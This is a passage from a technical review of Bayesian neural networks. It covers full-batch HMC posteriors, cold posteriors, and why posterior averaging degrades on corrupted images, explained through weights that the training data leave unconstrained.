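where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the prior. With $\lambda = 1$ the target is the true posterior. Dividing the whole expression by $\lambda$ shows that any other value changes the target to a distribution proportional to $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)^{1/\lambda}\, p(w)$. Seligmann and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.2$ for Bayes by Backprop on CIFAR-10, which is the same as counting every training image five times. Keripale and colleagues multiplied the KL term by 0.00001. If their measure of fit is an average over the 3,592 training objects, as is usual, each object counts about 28 times.

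The other methods also depart from Bayes' rule. Ovadia and colleagues fit the width of the prior to the data for their variational CIFAR-10 network, and Reichlin and colleagues give every random walk the same probability, regardless of where it leads. These departures are not faults in methods meant to be useful, but they may be the reason such methods succeed when they do.

Comparing each method with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a more direct check. Seligmann and colleagues measured the total variation distance between each method's predictions and those of HMC on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The distance is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. These figures are for the highest corruption level.

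| Method | Accuracy | sECE | Distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 73.3% | −0.075 | 0.310 |
| Ensemble of SWAG models | 72.8% | +0.082 | 0.228 |
| SWAG | 69.6% | −0.012 | 0.277 |
| Single network (MAP) | 68.9% | −0.217 | 0.390 |
| Ensemble of dropout models | 66.6% | −0.069 | 0.234 |
| Ensemble of Bayes by Backprop models | 62.1% | −0.114 | 0.247 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 58.4% | −0.268 | 0.353 |

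Closeness to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) did not predict accuracy in this comparison. The deep ensemble was the most accurate method but one of the more distant from HMC. The ensemble of Bayes by Backprop models was considerably closer to HMC but 11 percentage points less accurate than the deep ensemble. The single network was the furthest from HMC, yet it was more accurate than HMC, which had an accuracy of 59.2%.

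The check is imperfect because the methods did not all use the same prior. Seligmann and colleagues also note a criticism that separate HMC runs agreed too little for their samples to represent the posterior faithfully. Even so, an approximation can evidently do better than the true posterior. One way is to leave out networks that the true posterior includes, such as those with arbitrary values for weights that the training data never constrain.

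## Nearly exact Bayesian inference on corrupted CIFAR-10 images

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Pavel Izmailov, Sharad Vikram, Matthew Hoffman and Andrew Gordon Wilson ran full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on a modern image network to learn how an accurate Bayesian model average behaves, without the distortions of faster approximations. This took an enormous amount of computation, and they did not recommend HMC for practical use. They found that the accurate average predicts well on ordinary images but surprisingly badly on many corrupted ones.

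### How HMC draws a network

HMC treats the weights $w$ as the position of a particle on a landscape with height

$$U(w) = -\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) - \log p(w)$$

so that networks with high posterior density lie in the valleys. A particle that only slid downhill would come to rest at the bottom of a valley, as ordinary training does. HMC keeps it moving by repeatedly giving it a random push:

1. Draw a momentum $r$ from a standard Gaussian, with one number for each weight. The particle's total energy is now $H(w, r) = U(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert r \rVert^2$.
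2. Simulate the particle's motion in many small "leapfrog" steps of size $\alpha$. Each step updates the momentum halfway, moves the weights, and then completes the momentum update:

$$r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\nabla U(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\nabla U(w)$$

3. Compare the energy at the end point $(w', r')$ with the energy at the start. Accept the new weights with probability $\min\big(1, \exp[H(w, r) - H(w', r')]\big)$. Otherwise, keep the old weights and count them as a sample again.
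4. Discard the momentum and return to step 1.

HMC simulates frictionless motion, which conserves energy, so with infinitely small steps it would accept every proposal. Finite steps introduce small errors, but the accept-or-reject step corrects for them, so the samples approach the true posterior as the run continues. Stochastic-gradient samplers don't have this guarantee at a fixed step size, because they estimate each gradient from a small batch of images, which adds noise, and they usually omit the accept-or-reject step.

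Larger steps cover the same distance with less computation but make larger errors. In one tuning test, the average acceptance probability fell from 72.2% at a step size of 0.00001 to 12.5% at 0.0005.

### The scale of the experiment

The main network was a modified ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues replaced batch normalisation because it makes the output for one training image depend on the others in its batch, so the likelihood is no longer a product over images. They also raised HMC's acceptance rate by replacing the usual activation function, which has a kink at zero, with a smooth one.

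Each weight had a Gaussian prior with variance 1/5. They set the length of each simulated path to $\tau = \pi\sigma/2$, where $\sigma$ is the prior's standard deviation. If the posterior were a round Gaussian of that width, the particle would complete a quarter of an oscillation. Its final position would then depend only on its random initial momentum, making successive samples independent. The real posterior has a much more complicated shape, but they argued that in large networks the prior largely determines its scale. With a step size of 0.00001, this path length requires 70,248 leapfrog steps per sample.

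The team ran three chains from different random starting points. They discarded the first 50 samples from each, drawn while the chain was still settling down, and kept the next 240, for a total of 720. Each leapfrog step takes a full pass through the training data, known as an epoch, so the whole run took about 61 million epochs, or 51 million without the discarded samples. At 300 epochs per network, the same computation would be enough to train about 200,000 networks by ordinary methods. The team divided the work among 512 TPU devices and used 40,960 of the 50,000 training images, or exactly 80 per device.

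In an earlier draft, the comparison networks trained on all 50,000 images and the ensemble had 10 networks. In the published version, every method trained on the same 40,960 images and the ensemble had 50 networks. Where the versions differ, the results below are from the published one.

### Whether the chains reached the posterior

HMC's guarantee holds only for an infinitely long run, so the team had to check whether 240 samples per chain were enough. They used R-hat, a standard diagnostic that compares the variance of a quantity across all the chains pooled together with its average variance within one chain. A value near 1 means a single chain varies about as much as all of them combined, while a large value means the chains have stayed in different places.

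About 91% of the R-hat values for the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images were below 1.1. Most values for the weights were also small, but some were very large, so the chains had not mixed in certain directions. Some of this is harmless, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but not the function. Two chains can therefore settle in different copies of the same region and still make identical predictions. For a fixed amount of computation, two chains predicted only slightly better than one and a third added almost nothing, which also suggests that the incomplete mixing did little harm to the predictions.

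In an online critique, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Lucius Bushnaq points out that the posterior is a distribution over weights. Agreement between predictions therefore can't show that the chains visited each basin in proportion to its share of the posterior. Bushnaq suspects that they jumped rapidly between basins and gave too much weight to small ones, which tend to generalise poorly.

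The objection about weights is sound, but the suggested mechanism is doubtful. HMC's accept-or-reject rule leaves the posterior unchanged, so a chain that moved freely between basins would visit them in the right proportions. The danger is that the chain gets stuck. Bushnaq also takes the study to have found that HMC generalises worse than ordinary training, but HMC did better on clean images. The critique relies on Bayesian updating being optimal. That optimality assumes that the model and prior are right, and it does not guarantee good predictions when the test images come from a different distribution.

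*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a better reason for caution. It found that sampling deep, nonlinear networks is feasible enough to be scientifically useful, but that measurements can look flat even while extremely slow changes continue. Three chains that agree may therefore all have missed the same region. The R-hat check on CIFAR-10 also used ordinary test images, and chains that agree on those could still disagree about a heavily pixelated photograph.

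Poor sampling probably doesn't fully explain HMC's trouble with corrupted images. In their follow-up, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues drew up to 1,200 samples for a small network trained on MNIST. Going from 100 samples to 1,200 raised accuracy only from 90.7% to 91.3% on one kind of noise, from 34.8% to 38.0% on digits with a stripe added, and from 22.3% to 23.4% on brightened digits. They also proved that an exact posterior would have a similar weakness, because weights that the training data never constrain keep the random values the prior gives them.

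### Accuracy, likelihood and calibration under corruption

On clean CIFAR-10 images, HMC was over five percentage points more accurate than the MAP solution, a single network. On the most heavily pixelated images, which people can still recognise, HMC classified 44% correctly and the MAP solution 69%.

Pixelation was an extreme case among the 16 corruptions, which followed the benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues. Average accuracy on the corrupted images was 70.9% for HMC, 71.0% for a single network trained in the ordinary way, and 77.0% for the deep ensemble. HMC had therefore lost its lead over the single network, but because their averages were almost equal, it must still have done better on some of the corrupted sets. Its deficit against the ensemble was much larger, at 6.1 percentage points.

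It would be odd even if nearly exact Bayesian inference only matched a single network on corrupted images. Models that are more accurate on ordinary test data are usually more accurate on related, shifted data too, which Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues cite as one reason to find the result surprising. Another is that Bayesian approximations that need less computation had often outperformed a single network under shift, so one would expect a closer approximation to outperform it by more.

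The follow-up repeated the test with a much smaller network of two convolutional and three fully connected layers. On clean images the BNN was more accurate than a deep ensemble of ten networks, but at the second-highest corruption intensity it did worse than a single MAP network on most corruptions, including all four kinds of noise. This held for both a Gaussian prior and the heavier-tailed Laplace prior. The ResNet-20 had also been most vulnerable to noise and blur, so the weakness does not depend on one architecture.

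How the BNN compares with the MAP solution depends on the type of shift. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues also tested the small network on STL-10, a separate collection of photographs that shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. There the BNN beat the MAP solution but was still well behind the ensemble.

HMC only partly lowered its confidence to match its lower accuracy, which made the lower accuracy more of a problem. For the ResNet-20 at the highest corruption intensity, HMC's average log-likelihood was slightly worse than the MAP solution's. For the small network, HMC had a better average log-likelihood and expected calibration error (ECE) than MAP, but both measures were much worse than the ensemble's under heavy corruption. They were also worse than MAP's on the strongest impulse noise and pixelation.

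Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues argue that a good representation of uncertainty should not amount to near-ignorance about a picture that is only slightly unusual and still easy to recognise. This is their answer to the view that a BNN should be unsure about unusual images, and that users should treat its uncertainty as a warning and ignore the prediction. The 2019 benchmark is also evidence against that view, because ensembles predicted shifted images better than a single network and gave better uncertainty estimates for unfamiliar ones.

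### Recognising images from other datasets

HMC did better when the task was only to detect unfamiliar images. The team tested how well the ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 could separate ordinary CIFAR-10 test images from those in two other datasets. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs of 100 other classes and looks much like CIFAR-10, while SVHN contains images of house numbers. The table gives the AUROC for each dataset.

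| Method | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

ODIN and the Mahalanobis method are designed specifically to detect out-of-distribution images. ODIN slightly alters each image and rescales the network's outputs to widen the gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar images. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal features lie from those typical of each training class. On CIFAR-100, HMC, the ensemble and ODIN performed almost equally well. On SVHN, HMC misranked about 12% of pairs, compared with about 1% for the Mahalanobis method.

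HMC's small advantage over the ensemble is weak evidence that disagreement between posterior networks identifies unfamiliar images, because both methods scored images by the averaged probability of the most likely class. Unlike mutual information, this score does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

The Mahalanobis method's lead is easier to interpret. The method compares an image's features with those of the training data, which is closer to testing whether the image is familiar.

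### Noisy digits and cold posteriors

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure in a simpler setting, a network trained on clean MNIST digits and tested on digits with heavy Gaussian noise. Individual networks drawn by HMC classified about 20% of the noisy digits correctly, compared with about 60% for ordinarily trained networks and 10% for guessing. So the HMC networks were already inaccurate before their predictions were averaged. Averaging can cancel errors that differ from one network to the next, but it can do little when each network is wrong so often.

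Their first diagnosis was that typical samples from the posterior are less robust to noise than the solutions that training finds. They proposed to sample instead from a cold posterior,

$$p_T(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \big(p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

with a temperature $T$ below 1. At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior. As $T$ approaches 0, it concentrates on the weights with the highest posterior density and the average approaches the MAP prediction. Lowering the temperature made HMC's predictions much more robust to noise.

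The formula suggests why. Raising a Gaussian prior to the power $1/T$ gives another Gaussian with $T$ times the variance. At $T = 0.01$, the cold posterior is therefore the posterior Bayes' rule would give if every training image counted 100 times and the prior's standard deviation were ten times smaller. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows more generally that a cold posterior is a proper Bayesian posterior for a different likelihood and prior. Cooling thus changes the model, including its prior over weights that the data barely constrain.

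On ordinary test images, HMC performed about equally well across a range of prior scales, and with Gaussian, mixture-of-Gaussians and logistic priors. A modeller who tuned the prior for accuracy on these images would have had little reason to choose a narrower one.

Cooling can improve robustness to noise, but it also concentrates the posterior around fewer networks. This removes some of the disagreement between networks that was supposed to signal unfamiliar inputs.

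Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested the remedy on more corruptions and found that its benefits were limited. On MNIST, a temperature of 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but made brightened and striped digits harder to classify, and it did not significantly improve performance on average. On CIFAR-10, it helped with noise but made only a marginal difference overall, and it significantly reduced performance on clean images. For a fully connected network on MNIST, they tried temperatures of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 with two prior variances. The two lower temperatures helped with Gaussian noise but did little for other corruptions.

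The CIFAR-10 comparison does not isolate the effect of temperature, because the cold posterior started from a prior variance of 1/3 and the ordinary BNN from 1/100. Cooling reduces the 1/3 to 1/300, so the two models' priors differed less than their temperatures suggest. The MNIST runs used a prior variance of 1/100 in both cases, so they are better evidence that cooling mainly helps with noise.

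### Training without augmentation

Cold posteriors were already controversial because Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) had reported in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that BNNs do worse at $T = 1$ than a single trained network, even on ordinary test data, and need a lower temperature to do well. The HMC study found little sign of this. On film reviews, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of the temperatures tried, and only calibration was slightly better at $T = 0.3$.

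Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image, such as shifted or mirrored ones. Wenzel and colleagues used augmentation in their main CIFAR-10 experiment. In one of their appendices, $T = 1$ was close to the best temperature when they turned augmentation off and replaced batch normalisation.

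Augmentation does not fit easily into Bayes' rule. A photograph and its mirror image are not two independent observations, yet the second may still add information, so it is unclear how much each copy should count in the likelihood. Random alterations also make the posterior density vary from one evaluation to the next, which makes HMC's energy comparison unreliable. The HMC study therefore used no augmentation for any method, and neither did the follow-up.

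This makes the comparison fair but limits how far it applies. Practitioners routinely augment their images, which makes ordinary networks more accurate. Seligmann and colleagues' single ResNet-20 reached 92.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images, somewhat above HMC's roughly 90%, so HMC's lead of over five points was over a fairly weak baseline. Augmentation might also have taught the sampled networks to ignore some of the changes that confused them. Mirroring would hardly help against noise, but training on blurred or noisy copies might, though we can't tell from these experiments how much.

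### Sampling studies since 2021

Because the team released its HMC samples, others could test new ideas without repeating the computation. *Robustness to Corruption in Pre-Trained Bayesian Neural Networks* introduced ShiftMatch, which adjusts the spatial correlations in test images to match those in the training images before the sampled networks classify them. This leaves the likelihood of the training data unchanged, so the old samples remain valid. Accuracy on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images improved greatly. The networks sampled in 2021 had evidently learned features that could still be useful once the corrupted images looked more like the training data. However, ShiftMatch needs a batch of corrupted images, which the original test did not provide.

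Work on newer samplers has focused on reducing computation. *Position* (2026) argues for sampling in BNNs but concedes that HMC has been slow and hard to configure in high dimensions, and that its need for full-batch gradients has limited its use on large datasets. Some recent results on ordinary images are encouraging. In *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo* (2025), parallel HMC chains with a single leapfrog step per proposal reached about 90.8% on CIFAR-10. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) used ten stochastic-gradient chains on a small ResNet with 76,106 weights, and found that sampling gave better predictions and uncertainty estimates than other approximate methods. Neither result bears on the 2021 finding about corrupted images, because HMC also did well on ordinary images.

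The closest recent test under distribution shift comes from *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025). Its method aims to make stochastic-gradient samples more diverse, since successive samples from one chain tend to resemble each other. It writes each weight matrix $W$ as a product of three matrices, $W = PVQ$, and samples all three. After each draw it multiplies them back together, so the final network is no larger than the original. The factorisation changes the directions and sizes of the sampler's steps, which lets it explore more of the posterior in the same time.

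Kim and colleagues used HMC as the reference for a good posterior sample and found that their sampler produced more diverse networks than the standard one. Without cooling the posterior, it also outperformed the standard sampler and other baselines on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. This shows that a sampler can be made more robust in practice, but it does not contradict the 2021 result. The method still uses noisy gradients and has no accept-or-reject step, so its samples may be robust because they depart from the exact posterior. The 2021 study had already found that deep ensembles and stochastic-gradient samplers can generalise well even though their predictive distributions differ from HMC's.

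*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave like Bayesian Models?* (Pituk et al., 2025) gives another reason not to substitute low-compute approximations for the posterior. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether a model receives its data all at once or in batches. Pituk and colleagues tested variational inference, the Laplace approximation, SWAG and a stochastic-gradient sampler on synthetic regression problems and real images. They found that these methods updated inconsistently and lost information from earlier data when new data arrived.

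No later study appears to have repeated the 2021 full-batch experiment on corrupted images at the same scale. The direct evidence still comes from one large network and several small ones, all trained without data augmentation.

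## MNIST's constant pixels: weights that the training data never constrain

The HMC study found that networks drawn from an accurate posterior handle noisy digits much worse than ordinarily trained ones, but it only partly explained why. Later in 2021, in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov and colleagues traced much of this problem to weights that have no effect on any training prediction. Their simplest example comes from the edges of MNIST's images, where the digits sit in the middle of a black square. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports that 65 of the 784 pixels are black in all 70,000 images.

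### A weight multiplied by zero

In a fully connected network, every unit in the first hidden layer has its own weight for every pixel. If $x^i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is its weight in hidden unit $j$, the unit outputs

$$z_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i x^i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

where $b_j$ is a bias and $\phi$ is the activation function. Suppose pixel $k$ is zero in every training image. The product $x^k w_{kj}$ is then zero as well, whatever the weight, so $w_{kj}$ never affects the likelihood.

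Suppose also that the prior treats $w_{kj}$ as independent of all the other weights, written $W_-$, as the usual Gaussian prior does. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(W_-, w_{kj} \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid W_-)\, p(W_-)}{p(\mathcal{D})}\; p(w_{kj}) = p(W_- \mid \mathcal{D})\, p(w_{kj})$$

The posterior for $w_{kj}$ is exactly its prior, so each network drawn from the posterior has a random value for this weight, however many digits the training set contains. The MAP solution maximises the product of the likelihood and the prior, so it sets $w_{kj}$ to the value with the highest prior density, which is zero for a Gaussian centred on zero.

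Izmailov and colleagues drew the weights that enter a hidden unit as 28-by-28 pictures. The MAP weights have a clear structure and fade to zero near the edges, while the weights from a posterior sample look like static all over.

### When the border lights up

None of this matters while the border stays black. Suppose, though, that 100 pixels were always black in training and that a noisy camera now adds an independent random amount $\varepsilon_i$ to each of them. With a prior variance of 0.01, which Izmailov and colleagues used for their Gaussian prior on MNIST, and noise of standard deviation 1, these pixels change each hidden unit's input by an amount with variance

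$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{100} w_{ij}\,\varepsilon_i\Big) = 100 \times 0.01 \times 1^2 = 1$$

Noise of standard deviation 3, the level in their Gaussian-noise test, raises this to $100 \times 0.01 \times 3^2 = 9$. MNIST's 65 permanently black pixels would add 0.65 at the lower level and 5.85 at the higher one. In the MAP solution the 100 border weights are zero, so the border adds nothing at either level.

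For comparison, a clean image whose 784 pixels have an average squared value of 1 would give a hidden unit an input of variance 7.84 if all the unit's weights were drawn from the same prior. Training makes some weights larger than the prior would suggest, but a variance of 9 is still a lot of interference from pixels that carry no information about the digit. Noise in the border adds error only to the BNN, on top of the error that noise in the middle of the image causes in both kinds of network.

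Izmailov and colleagues also analysed the extreme case in which a single formerly black pixel becomes brighter and brighter. Eventually its term outweighs everything else in the network, and the class that a sampled network predicts depends only on that network's weights and no longer on the rest of the image. Their proof requires an activation function such as the ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. It also requires that the pixel's random weights favour one class by some margin and that the other weights are bounded. A Gaussian prior allows weights of any size, so it strictly violates the last condition, but cutting off its far tails would make little practical difference.

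### Why the errors do not average out

The random weights have a mean of zero, so one might hope that their effects would cancel in the Bayesian model average. In a linear model they do. Suppose a regression model predicts $w^\top x$, the training inputs all lie in some subspace, and a test input moves out of it by a vector $v$ at right angles. With a zero-mean Gaussian prior of variance $\alpha^2$ for each weight, the prediction changes by

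$$w^\top v \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\ \alpha^2 \lVert v \rVert^2\big)$$

The mean prediction stays the same and the variance grows with the distance moved, which is how people hope a BNN will behave. In Bayesian linear regression, the posterior mean and the MAP solution are the same, so averaging can't make the central prediction worse. The same is true of Gaussian process regression.

A neural network loses this protection at its first activation function. A ReLU unit that receives an input of 1 from the digit outputs 1. Adding Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance 9 to that input raises the unit's average output to about 1.76, because the ReLU replaces negative inputs with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. With the same noise, a unit that receives −1 from the digit averages about 0.76 instead of 0. The next layer combines these distorted values and applies another nonlinearity.

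The same contrast appears when the Laplace approximation is used on ordinary data. In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) fitted a small network to a noisy one-dimensional curve and placed a Gaussian around its trained weights. They allowed uncertainty only along the directions in weight space that most affected the training loss. They dropped directions with no effect on the loss, which would have kept the full prior variance. With 1,000 training points and the standard Bayesian weighting of the data, they had to include 43 directions, many only weakly constrained, before the 90% intervals covered 90% of held-out points. By then the mean prediction had clearly deteriorated.

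When Edeling and Coveney replaced the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights, the mean necessarily returned to the trained network's prediction, but the intervals were much too narrow. With 50 directions, the most they allowed, nominal 95% intervals covered only about 40% of the held-out points.

### From black pixels to any linear dependence

Permanently black pixels are only part of the problem, so deleting them would not fully solve it. They are also somewhat peculiar to MNIST. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) reports that Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in the same format, has significantly fewer pixels that never or hardly ever change.

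The same argument applies, however, to pixels that do vary, provided that they vary together. Suppose two pixels always have equal brightness in the training images. Their contribution to a hidden unit is

$$w_1 x^1 + w_2 x^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2)(x^1 + x^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - w_2)(x^1 - x^2)$$

The last term is zero throughout training, so the data can constrain the sum of the two weights but not their difference, which keeps its prior distribution. When noise makes the pixels unequal at test time, this random difference affects the network's output.

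Izmailov and colleagues state the general result for $m$ input features. It assumes that the first-layer weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors $\mathcal{N}(0, \alpha^2)$, independent of the rest of the network, and that every training input satisfies the same linear equation,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i x^i = c_0, \qquad \text{with } \sum_{i=0}^{m} c_i^2 = 1$$

Then, for each hidden unit $j$:

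- The combination $\sum_i c_i w_{ij} - c_0 b_j$ has posterior $\mathcal{N}(0, \alpha^2)$, the same as its prior.
- The MAP solution sets this combination to zero.
- With ReLU activations, the Bayesian model average changes when a test input violates the equation, while the MAP prediction does not depend on the size of the violation.

The proof reduces the general case to the black-pixel case. It treats the bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, then rotates the axes so that one points along the vector $c$. Every training input has a coordinate of zero on that axis. An independent Gaussian prior with equal variances is unchanged by rotation, so the new weights are still independent and the lemma applies. The result is stated for Gaussian priors because a Laplace prior does not keep its form when rotated, although the experiments found similar failures with Laplace priors.

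The general version is necessary even for MNIST if the pixels are rescaled by subtracting an average brightness. A pixel that is always black then has a constant nonzero value instead of 0. A change in the bias can cancel a change in that pixel's weight, so the training data leave one combination of the two unconstrained.

Convolutional networks need a different condition because they slide one small filter across the whole image. The filter applies the same weights to the black border and the digit, so black pixels alone don't leave any weight unconstrained. But if every $K \times K$ patch from the training images, including any padding, satisfies the same linear equation, the corresponding combination of filter weights keeps its prior distribution, and the other conclusions follow as before.

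Exact equations are rare in photographs, but a near miss can have almost the same effect. Bayesian linear regression gives a rough idea of how near it has to be. If $n$ training inputs have variance $s^2$ along one of their principal directions and the labels have noise variance $\sigma^2$, the weight along that direction has posterior variance

$$\frac{1}{1/\alpha^2 + n s^2/\sigma^2}$$

With 60,000 examples, a prior variance of 0.01 and a noise variance of 1, a direction along which the inputs have a standard deviation of 0.01 keeps 94% of its prior variance, while one with a standard deviation of 0.1 keeps 14%. A neural network's likelihood is more complicated, but the posterior should likewise stay close to the prior wherever the data barely vary.

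The problem can also start in a hidden layer. As long as a hidden unit outputs zero for every training image, the data don't constrain the weights that receive its output, just as they don't constrain the weights attached to a pixel that is always black. Linear dependencies matter because ordinary layers take linear combinations of their inputs. For a network that multiplies its inputs, each raised to a learned power, Izmailov and colleagues showed that the harmful regularities are products that stay constant across the training data.

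### Testing the mechanism

Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions in a dataset and ranks them by how much the data vary along each one. Izmailov and colleagues projected the first-layer weights of their MNIST networks onto these directions. Along directions in which the images hardly varied, the weights sampled by HMC followed the prior almost exactly, and the MAP weights were close to zero. They found the same pattern in a convolutional network when they used the principal components of 5-by-5 image patches.

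They then added noise to the test digits along only 50 directions at a time. The BNN and the MAP solution were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions with the highest variance, but only the MAP solution remained very robust to noise along the 50 with the lowest. A general weakness in the BNN, such as poor sampling, seems unlikely to explain this difference.

This second test only confirms the theory for directions with exactly zero variance. MNIST has at least 65 of these, one for each permanently black pixel, so the 50 lowest-variance directions all have zero variance. The patch projections are better evidence that subtler regularities also leave weights free, though they don't measure how much damage those weights do.

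### Corrupted digits

The broader tests used MNIST-C, a set of 15 corruptions of the MNIST test images. Mu and Gilmer (2019) chose them from 31 candidates and set their severity to lower models' accuracy while keeping the digits readable to people. In their tests, a simple convolutional network correctly classified 99.22% of clean digits and an average of 91.21% across the corruptions.

Izmailov and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. They tested a convolutional network and a fully connected one with two hidden layers of 256 units. The table gives some results for the fully connected network. Mean-field variational inference uses an independent Gaussian for each weight. "Stripe" inverts the brightness in a vertical band through the middle of the image, and "Canny edges" replaces the digit with its outlines.

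| Test images | MAP | Mean-field variational | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Canny edges | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

The results broadly fit the theory. HMC scored within a third of a point of MAP on clean digits but 27 points below it under Gaussian noise. This noise spreads variance evenly over all directions, so it breaks every linear dependence in the data. BNNs did comparatively well when the corruption sheared, scaled, rotated or shifted the digit. For example, a convolutional BNN was very robust to shifts, which leave the set of 5-by-5 patches essentially unchanged.

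In the most dramatic result, a convolutional BNN with a Laplace prior fell to the level of random guessing on brightened and foggy digits, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy on both. The propositions about constant directions don't cover this case, because overall brightness is not constant across MNIST's patches: a patch of background is darker than a patch with a pen stroke in it. Izmailov and colleagues offer a separate explanation.

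Brightness and fog raise the average pixel by 1.44 and 0.89 standard deviations. If one adds a constant $a$ to every pixel of an image $x$, a filter with weights $w_{rs}$ responds, away from the edges, with

$$\mathrm{conv}(w, x + a) = \mathrm{conv}(w, x) + a \sum_{r,s} w_{rs}$$

so its output shifts everywhere by the same amount. If the filter's weights add up to a sufficiently negative number, every output falls below zero, the ReLU replaces all of them with zero, and the later layers receive nothing from that filter. The size of the prior may have made this worse. The Laplace prior in the comparison had a variance of 1/3, more than thirty times that of the Gaussian prior.

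Networks that don't use Bayesian averaging can also fail on the brightness and fog corruptions. Mu and Gilmer found that one network trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a classifier, scored 10.36% on brightened digits. A capsule network, an alternative to the usual convolutional design, scored 16.31% on foggy ones. Both were over 98% accurate on clean digits. Accuracy near chance under brightness or fog is therefore weak evidence for the unconstrained-weight mechanism, much weaker than the results under noise.

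Changing the shape of the prior did not remove the problem. Izmailov and colleagues tried Gaussian and Laplace priors at several scales, and two other families that include heavier-tailed distributions. Some of these priors matched or beat MAP on particular corruptions, and Student-t priors did so on all the geometric corruptions, but every family did badly under Gaussian noise, brightness and fog. Each of these priors gives the weights on border pixels the same distribution as the weights on central pixels. A remedy has to treat constant directions differently, as the covariance prior in the same paper does.

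### Photographs, house numbers and tiny training sets

CIFAR-10 photographs have no black border, but neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so the differences between them vary relatively little. Independent noise in each pixel enlarges those differences. This is consistent with the small BNN performing worse than the MAP solution under all four kinds of noise.

Blur is harder to explain this way. It makes neighbouring pixels more alike, which should reduce the effect of weights that respond to their differences, yet the larger ResNet-20 was vulnerable to both blur and noise. Silent hidden units in deeper layers may be involved, but Izmailov and colleagues derived that possibility mathematically and did not test it. Their propositions explain noise on CIFAR-10 better than the full set of corruptions, which includes pixelation, where the ResNet-20 had a large deficit.

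To test domain shift, they ran networks trained on MNIST on cropped, greyscale photographs of house numbers from SVHN. The convolutional BNNs were nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than the MAP solution and the deep ensemble. House numbers have textured surroundings where MNIST has plain black, so we would expect them to break regularities in the training patches. But the fully connected networks all performed about equally, although in theory their border weights are vulnerable too. Perhaps a fully connected network trained on centred digits transfers so poorly to photographs that the BNN could not do much worse than the others.

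The BNN outperformed the MAP solution on STL-10, so a change of source does not always reverse the ranking. Under this theory, the ranking should depend on whether the new images vary along directions in which the training images do not.

A training set can also leave directions unexplored simply by being small. Fifty images span at most 49 dimensions around their average, so at least 735 of MNIST's 784 directions are constant in such a set. Ordinary test digits will vary along many of them. Izmailov and colleagues trained the fully connected network on small subsets and tested it on ordinary MNIST digits:

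| Training images | MAP | HMC |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| 100 | 74.3% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.2% | 90.3% |

In the first row, a single network was 13 points more accurate than the average over the posterior, even though the test images were neither corrupted nor from a different source. This conflicts with the common advice to use Bayesian methods on small datasets. The gap disappeared by 1,000 training images. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a sample of that size has much the same low-variance directions as the full dataset, so ordinary test digits also vary little along them. The experiment supports the idea that the harm depends on a mismatch between these directions in training and test data, though three rows of results cannot rule out other effects of a prior on a small dataset.

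### Why most approximations escape

The mechanism explains why approximate Bayesian methods often helped under distribution shift in the earlier benchmarks. Most of these methods never gave the unconstrained weights random values on the scale of the prior.

Deep ensembles are the simplest case. Each member approximates a MAP solution. The likelihood doesn't depend on the border weights, so only weight decay changes them, and every training step brings them closer to zero. All the members end up with almost no response to the border, and so does their average.

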